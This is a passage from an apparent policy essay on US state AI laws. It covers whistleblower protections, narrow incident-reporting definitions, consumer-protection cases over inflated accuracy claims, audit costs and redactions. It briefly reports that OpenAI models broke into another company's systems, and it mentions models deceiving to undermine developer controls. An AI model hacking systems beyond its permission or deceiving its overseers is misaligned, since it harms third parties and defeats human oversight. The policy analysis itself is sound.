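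The AI laws in New York State and Illinois avoid part of this problem. They require large developers to file a disclosure statement, and the state publishes a list of those that have filed. If a company on the Illinois list publishes no audit report in 2028, outsiders can reasonably ask why. A company could still stay off the list by wrongly claiming to fall below the thresholds, but few companies are that large, and their revenue is hard to hide.

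### Employees who report

Protecting whistleblowers can deter false claims as effectively as a much larger fine, because a provider that rigs a test needs everyone who knows about it to stay silent. Suppose 20 employees know, and each independently has a 5% chance of telling the authorities. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance to 1%, the combined chance falls to about 18%, and the penalty needed to deter a false claim worth $2 million to the provider rises from about $3 million to $11 million.

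Employees don't decide independently whether to report, because they have the same managers and often own stock in the company. They may all stay silent for the same reason, or one may encourage others to speak up.

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. In court, the employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, give the person who reported a monthly update, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, except with anyone accused in the report.

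These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found a falsified result while fixing a server might not qualify. Contractors don't qualify because legislators removed them from the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. California's general whistleblower protections remain in place and may help other employees who report a violation of law.

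Illinois has similar rules for the same narrow group. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* notes that the bill also changes the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on other laws.

An employee who knew that the clinic's provider had faked its dosage results would probably have to rely on general law, because the false figure has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not a message to the pharmacist. Starting in 2027, the attorney general has to publish only anonymous totals of these reports, so a clinic would usually learn what an insider had reported only if the state took action.

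### Incidents as evidence

When an AI system harms someone outside the company, the victim may have evidence that the company can't edit. Incident reporting is supposed to alert the authorities to such events quickly, but the state laws define a *critical safety incident* narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

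*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, but the state concluded that the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to events that actually cause harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, blames the gap on Governor Gavin Newsom's earlier veto of the broader SB 1047. The attorney general could still investigate, but only after learning of the incident some other way.

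A narrow definition spares officials from reading thousands of trivial reports, but it also excludes near misses, which may be the best warning of a later disaster. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Singer and colleagues also argue that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

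Members of the public can also use California's reporting system, but officials don't have to review those reports. The pharmacist could report a dangerous dose, though it wouldn't meet the definition. The clinic's record of the question and answer would be more useful to a consumer-protection agency.

### Claims without evidence behind them

US consumer-protection law is the most relevant to the clinic because it applies to ordinary product claims. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. An agency can therefore demand the provider's evidence and act if there isn't enough, without having to ask the chatbot 30,000 questions to show that it exceeds the advertised error rate.

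Texas has used its consumer law in a case very like the clinic's. At least four large Texas hospitals used software from Pieces Technologies that summarised patients' records. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general's office said its investigation had found that the company's accuracy figures were probably inaccurate. Supporting the advertised rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 graded summaries with no severe error, by the rule of three.

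Pieces denied wrongdoing and settled without paying a fine. It agreed that if it advertises accuracy figures again, it will explain what they mean and how it calculates them. Those explanations would help a hospital more than a fine would, because staff can judge a figure better once they know how the company defines "severe".

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case in 2025 against Workado, which advertised that its software could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, barely better than chance. The settlement barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence and required it to notify eligible customers, but didn't impose a fine.

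These cases came after customers had already bought the products, and the penalties were too light to deter a larger company. Agencies also take on only a few cases a year. They can act most easily against precise claims, so a cautious provider has a reason to replace "fewer than one in 10,000" with "designed with safety in mind". The clinic can resist that with a contract that states the figure, defines it and requires the provider to keep the supporting evidence. If the provider broke the contract, the clinic could sue without waiting for an agency.

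### Cost, secrecy and security

Audits are a small expense for the companies the Illinois law covers, although companies complain about the cost. Even if a yearly audit cost $1 million, as Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderately thorough one, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Companies also complain that different state laws multiply the work, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes these laws as an emerging patchwork. However, the laws share most of their definitions, so a developer can reuse much of its paperwork. The same audit could ruin a start-up, which is a good reason for the revenue threshold, but the threshold also exempts a small company selling medical chatbots from all these duties.

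Security is a more serious objection, because an auditor's notes could help someone steal a model or defeat its safeguards. In Illinois, developers may require auditors to work on the premises and may restrict what they write down, copy or take away. Those limits reduce the danger but also make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work.

All three state laws let companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for at least five years. An investigator with a subpoena could later compare the two versions, which should discourage a company from hiding a bad finding by calling it a trade secret.

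The company still decides what to remove, and in Illinois even the copy it must send the state is redacted. Auditors could add a signed statement saying whether the redactions change what a reader would conclude. METR did something similar at Anthropic when it listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss. A signed statement would reveal no secrets, and readers would know when the company had removed the most unfavourable parts of a favourable report.
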